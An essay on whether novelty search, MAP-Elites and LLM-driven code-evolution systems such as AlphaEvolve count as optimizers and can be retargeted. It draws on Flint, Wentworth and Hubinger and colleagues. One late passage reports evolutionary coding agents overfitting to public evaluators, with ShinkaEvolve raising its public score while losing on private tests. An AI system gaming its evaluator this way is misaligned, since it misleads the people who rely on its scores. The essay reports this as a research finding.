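A size limit continually disturbs an archive, because an archive at its limit has to lose an entry whenever it gains one. Suppose that the eight-cell archive has room for only six entries, accepts a robot only if its cell is empty, and deletes entries at random. It can never fill all eight cells. Once it has filled six, it keeps moving among the 28 patterns with exactly six filled cells, out of the 247 patterns that the limit allows. These 28 patterns can still be a target set, because Flint allows a system to keep moving within its target.

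Forgetting can also keep a search from ever visiting parts of the space, as it did with the smaller archives in the spiral experiments by Salehi and colleagues. An archive divided into a grid of cells did not cover the spiral within 1,000 generations either, even though a cell stays filled once the search has reached it. When parents came only from the current population, the search did not return to regions it had left. Choosing parents from the grid, as in MAP-Elites, made returning possible, but only if the search picked one particular cell, which happened too rarely. Coverage improved greatly when Salehi and colleagues favored parents whose offspring had recently landed in empty cells.

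A search can therefore have only one possible end state and still not get close to it in a run of realistic length. Flint suggests that the definition could include a time limit, because all physical systems eventually decay. A system would then only have to tend towards its target up to time $T$. The limit would matter here too, since a MAP-Elites search on the spiral might meet the definition with a very long limit but not with one of 1,000 generations.

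### Does spreading out count as reaching a target?

If Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx are right that novelty search eventually samples behaviors uniformly, the population tends towards an even spread, like a gas in a box. Flint considers a similar case, the universe, which drifts towards maximum entropy. Almost all possible configurations are close to maximum entropy, so the target set is nearly as large as the basin, and the universe is at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

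Some readers disagreed. One gave the example of a metal bar whose temperature evens out. If we describe the bar by its temperature at each point, uniform temperature is a small target that a huge range of other states lead to. The target looks large only if we count microscopic arrangements. Another reader argued that a system that gets nearly everything into its target should count as a strong optimizer, however large the target is.

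In the example, 93% of genomes land in cell 1, so a random population of 800 robots would have about 744 there. Evenly spread populations are therefore extremely rare among populations of genomes, even though about 99% of the ways to assign 800 robots to eight cells put between 70 and 130 in every cell. If selection for novelty stopped and mutation favored no particular genomes, most of the robots would eventually drift back to cell 1. The population stays spread out only because the search keeps selecting for novelty, whereas a gas stays spread out by itself. This makes the population's even spread a better candidate for a target than the maximum entropy of a gas.

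*Defining optimization* raises a related problem about ergodic systems, whose trajectories eventually spread out over all their possible states. In a sense these systems can't optimize, because they don't stay near any target. Yet physical laws are often ergodic and we still see what looks like optimization, so Dovetail's researchers suggest that optimization can be a temporary property of a trajectory. A lineage in novelty search resembles an ergodic system because it keeps wandering through the whole behavior space. An archive that never deletes entries doesn't resemble one, because it can't return to an emptier pattern. But if extinctions recur, the grid empties and refills indefinitely, and it moves towards a full pattern only between extinctions.

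### When there is no final state

In an unbounded behavior space, the archive can always gain another cell, so it has no full pattern to return to. Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, raised a similar problem in reply to Flint. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target speed, because they will always try to go faster. Ngo suggested replacing the target set with a utility function that the system tends to increase despite disturbances. One of Flint's own examples, a person trying to make money, also has no final state, because a bank balance has no upper limit.

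A novelty search that never deletes entries can pass Ngo's version of the test in an unbounded space if the utility function is the number of filled cells. If someone deletes 100 of its 1,000 filled cells, the number will climb past 1,000 again, but not necessarily with the same cells, because the search has no particular archive to return to.

Flint worried that any system would fit some preference ordering. Ngo's counterexample was a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If someone moves the rock out of the box, nothing else happens, so the only function that fits is one that gives every state the same value. Flint agreed that this should not count and asked for a way to measure how tightly a function constrains a system. Such a measure would have to give a score of zero to a constant function and a very low score to one that only rewards entropy. It would also be useful for unbounded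 archives, because even random sampling fills more cells if it never deletes anything.

Ngo would rather define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning towards a goal, than by its outcomes. Novelty search doesn't plan, so it would fail this test. Evolution would fail too, so Ngo thought the definition would probably have to be broader.

A search can lack a final state even in a bounded space. In AURORA, for example, each retraining of the encoder can change which archives count as full. In ordinary MAP-Elites, the user fixes a finite grid, and the program can assign any behavior outside it to the nearest cell. Lehman and Miikkulainen did this with robots that walked off their 16-by-16-meter grid. The pattern of filled cells then has an end state. But if fitness is speed and nothing limits how fast a robot can go, a faster robot can always replace the one in a cell,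 so the search never reaches a final set of robots.

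## Can these searches be pointed at a different target?

Only some systems that return to the same target after a disturbance are easy to redirect. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change gives it a new target set and leaves it an optimizing system. A robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot is retargetable, because changing a few numbers in its memory makes it carry the vase to another spot. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not, because someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball stops. A tree is in between, because someone would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once to change the shape of its leaves.

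John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, describes a related property of general-purpose search, which takes a goal from a fairly wide class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. One example is A*, an algorithm that finds routes through a network. It explores outwards from the start and prioritizes routes that seem likely to be short overall, often estimating the remaining distance as a straight line to the end. A user can enter new start and end points and get a new route from the same code.

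Flint's and Wentworth's accounts can disagree. Suppose a programmer has written Seattle's coordinates into a route finder, so that it accepts a start but no destination. Editing two stored numbers would send its routes to Portland, which makes it retargetable in Flint's sense. But without that edit it can only find routes to Seattle, so it doesn't qualify under Wentworth's account. *Searching for Search*, an essay about looking for search processes inside neural networks, agrees with Wentworth that the target of a general-purpose search has to be an input and can't be part of the search process itself.

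### Which inputs could hold a goal?

In an ordinary evolutionary search, the fitness function specifies the goal. If the user moves the goal of the maze to another corner, the distance $d_g$ in the fitness function changes, and the search starts to favor robots that stop near the new corner, though it may still get stuck in a dead end.

Novelty search takes a descriptor, a distance function, the number of neighbors $k$ and a rule for adding robots to the archive. If the user changes the descriptor from final position to total distance traveled, the same code spreads robots over distances instead of over the floor. This retargets the archive on both accounts, because the change is small and the class of possible descriptors is wide. But none of these inputs lets the user tell the search to send a robot to a particular spot.

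A user who knows where the goal is can partly direct novelty search toward it by changing the distance function. Suppose a corridor is 10 units long, the goal is in the last unit, and the user multiplies all distances within that unit by 100. The last unit now counts as 100 units out of 109. If novelty search eventually spreads robots evenly over the behavior space by this new measure, about 92% of them will stop in the last unit instead of 10%. They still won't settle on one spot, because each spot becomes less novel as robots visit it.

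Adding a false entry to the archive can also steer the search. In the earlier example with behaviors between −2 and 4, an ideal novelty search goes to 4 first, but a false entry at 4 would send it to −2 instead. One of Flint's readers described a similar trick with a thermostat, which will heat a room further if someone turns up the dial or makes its thermometer read too low. Unlike a thermostat, which keeps the room at the new temperature, novelty search stops favoring −2 as soon as it has stored a robot there.

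Novelty search also uses a check that stops a run when a robot reaches the goal. With this check, it takes in a goal and returns a robot that reaches it, as it usually did on the hard maze. Wentworth judges a search by whether its output does well on the goal, not by how the search works internally, so this combination might qualify if it succeeded for a wide range of goals. But random sampling with the same check would also qualify, given enough time. *Searching for Search* describes a target as something that steers a search towards particular solutions. The check doesn't steer the search, because until a robot reaches the goal, the program selects the same parents wherever the goal is.

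MAP-Elites takes a descriptor, a division into cells and a fitness function, so the user can choose what should vary and what counts as good. In the earlier maze example, the fitness function rewards short routes. Reversing its sign would fill the grid with robots that take long routes to each square.

The user can also direct MAP-Elites at a single goal by giving it only one cell. It then replaces its current candidate only with a better one, as an ordinary hill climber does. If every candidate has the same fitness, MAP-Elites fills empty cells but never replaces an occupant. Novelty search can't become a hill climber in this way, because it selects parents at random when its descriptor gives every robot the same value.

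### Is the novelty rule an explicitly represented objective?

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possibilities for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. This definition depends on the system's internal structure, not only its behavior. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle without running an optimization algorithm, although the person who designed it searched through possible tools for one that would work.

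Novelty search fits this definition at the level of single candidates, because its code contains a formula for scoring novelty and the program keeps the robots that score highest. The definition allows scores to change during the run and does not require the objective to describe what the user wants.

It doesn't follow that the robots are optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. Training optimizes a neural network to classify images accurately, but the network doesn't generally search for anything when it classifies an image. Similarly, novelty search can select a network because it took its robot to an unusual place, even if the network only turns the robot when a wall is close.

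The definition is harder to apply to the archive. MAP-Elites improves the QD-score without representing it, and no part of the code in a real novelty search corresponds to the largest gap in the whole space.

If optimization requires an explicitly represented objective, neither program optimizes its archive, even if its choices improve it. That requirement seems too strict for programs whose code anyone can read, since we can check directly how each choice affects the archive. This structural definition is more useful for a trained neural network, because people want to predict how the network will behave in new situations from its internal workings.

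The definition may also be too broad, because it covers a search for candidates with a high scrambled score, the rule discussed earlier that would probably do no better than random selection. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for us to expect a coherent objective, but they say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. The scrambled score suggests that it isn't sufficient.

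### Choosing a goal after the run

A finished archive can be used for goals that nobody specified before the run. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used a MAP-Elites archive to help robots recover from damage. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described its gait. The descriptor recorded the share of time each leg touched the ground. With five possible values per leg, the grid had $5^6 = 15{,}625$ cells. Fitness was how far the robot walked in five seconds. MAP-Elites stored about 13,000 gaits after 40 million evaluations in a simulator, which took about two weeks on one computer.

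When the real robot was damaged, it searched this map instead of inventing a gait from scratch. It repeated three steps:

1. Choose a gait from the map and try it.
2. Measure how fast the robot moved, using a camera on board.
3. Update the predicted speeds of that gait and similar ones.

The rule for choosing the next gait balances a high predicted speed against uncertainty about the prediction:

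$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \big(\mu_t(x) + \kappa\,\sigma_t(x)\big)$$

Here $\mu_t(x)$ is the speed that the robot predicts for gait $x$ after $t$ trials, $\sigma_t(x)$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and $\kappa$ sets how much weight the uncertainty gets. The robot stops once it measures a speed of at least 90% of the highest speed it still predicts. If the best prediction left in the map is 0.25 meters per second, a measured speed of 0.225 is enough.

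Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of this recovery process on the physical robot and compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | Gait from the map, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
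| Makeshift repair of a leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed about a minute and eight tries to find a working gait. In simulation, the same kind of trial-and-error search failed to find one when it had no map and had to search all 36 numbers directly.

However, the goal was to walk fast both before and after the damage, and only the robot's body had changed. A second experiment, with an eight-jointed arm that drops a ball into a bin, comes closer to retargeting. The descriptor was the gripper's final position, and fitness favored postures in which all the joints had similar angles. MAP-Elites stored more than 11,000 postures over 20 million simulated evaluations, without any information about where the bin would be.

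Afterwards, Cully and colleagues gave the arm a new objective. If the bin is at position $b$, the predicted value of the posture that reaches position $x$ is

$$P(x) = -\lVert x - b \rVert$$

so the closest posture ranks highest, and the similarity of the joint angles no longer counts. They tested 14 kinds of damage, with 15 separately built maps for each. The gripper got within 5 centimeters of the center of the bin in every run for 12 of them, and in 60% and 80% of runs for the other two. In those two cases, the postures that would have worked were not in the map. Cully and colleagues mainly blame the descriptor, which recorded where the gripper ended up but left out other important differences between postures.

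### Is it the search or the lookup that is retargetable?

The lookup takes the new goal as input. For another bin, the user changes only $b$, and the arm needs a few more trials instead of another 20 million evaluations. The lookup also fits Wentworth's account, since it accepts any position in the workspace and returns a posture for reaching it. Pointing MAP-Elites itself at a different goal would require changing its descriptor or fitness function and running it again.

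But the lookup works only because MAP-Elites spread postures over the whole workspace. A search for one bin position would have produced a posture for that position and perhaps little else. MAP-Elites used about 1,800 evaluations per stored posture. Cully and colleagues argue that searching for all kinds of behavior together is much quicker than searching for each separately, because a good solution of one kind can often be altered into a good solution of another.

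Wentworth distinguishes stored solutions from the heuristics that steer a search. Storing the answers to common subproblems mostly saves time and doesn't steer the search. The arm's archive is a store of this kind. It holds solutions for different gripper positions, but someone still has to choose where the gripper should go.

The choice of descriptor limits which goals the archive is useful for. Suppose the user wants the gripper to reach the bin from above. Each cell holds only the posture whose joint angles are most similar to one another. That posture may approach from the side, and MAP-Elites may have discarded one that would have worked. So the user can choose a goal after the run, but will usually have to express it in terms of the descriptor chosen beforehand.

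A successful lookup also doesn't show that the search that built the archive was optimizing. Someone could fill an archive with random postures and look up the one nearest to the bin. The archive built by MAP-Elites is better only insofar as it has fewer gaps or better postures.

### Language-model systems with a replaceable evaluator

Several recent systems combine an archive with language models that write programs, and they keep the goal in a separate component. In AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a starting program and a function that runs any new version and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

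1. It takes a parent program and some others from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
3. The user's function runs and scores the changed program.
4. The program and its scores go into the database.

In a search for large graphs with some property, for example, the evaluation function runs the program to produce a graph, checks that the graph has the property and returns its size. For a different problem, the user writes a different evaluation function and supplies a suitable starting program and instructions. Novikov and colleagues applied the system to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which was 56 years old.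 With other evaluation functions, it improved scheduling in Google's data centers, recovering 0.7% of their computing capacity on average, and made a component used in training the Gemini models 23% faster.

So AlphaEvolve is retargetable on both accounts, as long as a program can score the results. The evaluator defines the goal. The database keeps a varied supply of earlier programs for the prompts, combining ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", which are populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs.

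*ThetaEvolve* (2025) points out that Novikov and colleagues say little about how the database works, but the separation of features from score is visible in OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. Its grid sorts programs by features such as complexity and diversity, while the evaluator's score decides which program keeps a cell. *RankEvolve* (2026) uses code length and how much editing separates a program from the rest of the population. These features don't depend on the task, so the same grid can serve different goals. A short program that scores 60 can survive beside a long one that scores 90, whether the score measures search results or circle packing.

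Later systems keep this separation. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define a fitness function and a set of feature descriptors independently. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) gives its language-model agents a prompt with separate blanks for the task, the fitness measure and the features of the grid. *RadonBench* (2026) shows how little a new target can require. It applies OpenEvolve to a geometry problem with a fixed evaluator and a starting program that produced no solutions, and it lets the system change only four functions.

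Changing the evaluator is easy, but writing a good one may not be. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that guided the system towards valid solutions. A search can also exploit differences between the evaluator's target and the one people care about. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues took programs that four such systems had written for programming contests and rescored them on private tests. Two of the systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems scored. In one case, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests.

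### What happens without the archive or the novelty component?

If the evaluator defines the goal, removing the archive should leave the target unchanged and affect only how well the search reaches it. Novikov and colleagues tested a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the language model the same initial program every time instead of drawing on the database. It did clearly worse on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many spheres can touch a central one. But this version couldn't use any of its earlier discoveries, so the test doesn't separate the value of a diverse archive from that of building on past work.

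*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) tests novelty more directly. The system rejects new programs whose similarity to a stored one exceeds 0.95, and this filter strongly improved the results on the problem of packing circles into a square. When the system always chose the best program as the parent, it started well but soon stopped improving. It kept making progress when it chose parents at random with weights that favored good programs. The filter prevents the system from spending evaluations on near-copies, but it provides no information about how to pack circles.

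Assumpção and colleagues' system, CodeEvolve, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 problems. They ran ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, and found that no single component was enough. They credited the interaction of the components instead.

Other evidence suggests that the archive often matters less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. The first method sampled many independent programs from a language model and kept the best. It did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second gave the model a random selection of working programs from the previous round, regardless of score, and did at least as well on six.

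ShinkaEvolve beat both simple methods on some problems, including circle packing, where its novelty filter had helped so much. So the two results are compatible, and the value of the archive may depend on the problem. The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem and language models from 2025, so the results could differ with current models.

Changing the problem's formulation had a larger effect. On one problem, where lower values are better, AlphaEvolve and the three methods Gideoni and colleagues tested had all improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the evaluator to allow a larger class of functions, and all three methods reached 0.3482. That improvement is about 20 times as large, and it came from changing the evaluator, which specifies the goal and defines which solutions count.

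An archive doesn't prevent these systems from revisiting what they have already tried, either. Pelleriti and colleagues examined 121 runs and found that about 30% of the lines of code added during the search exactly matched lines deleted earlier. This resembles cycling in novelty search, though restoring a deleted line may sometimes be useful.

### Does retargetability matter for optimization?

One objection is that retargetability has little to do with whether something optimizes. It isn't necessary, because the ball in the valley is an optimizing system by Flint's definition, although no microscopic change would send it elsewhere. If the word means only that a small change leads to a different outcome, it isn't sufficient either. A railway switch can send a train to a different city, but if someone lifts the train onto another track, it won't return to its original route. Flint avoids this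 second problem by requiring that the system still optimize after the change, but then retargetability can't help us decide whether it was optimizing before.

Retargetability marks a narrower class of optimizing systems, those whose goal is separate enough from the rest of the machinery that someone can replace it. Flint uses retargetability to describe optimizing systems but doesn't include it in the definition. It matters in practice because a person who finds the right change can use the same system for another purpose. AlphaEvolve's users do this whenever they write a new evaluator, and nobody could do it with the ball.

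A stricter test would require the results to follow the new goal better than chance. MAP-Elites and novelty search can fail this test even when they can be given the new goal. A new descriptor changes what the search tries to spread out, but the search may cover that descriptor badly, as with facing direction in the hardest maze.

Wentworth also suggests a reason some searches would take a goal as an input. A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can first look for a route to Sacramento, and can use the same procedure for both if the destination is an input. Novelty search also reaches the end of a maze through intermediate places, but it never sets one of them as a destination.
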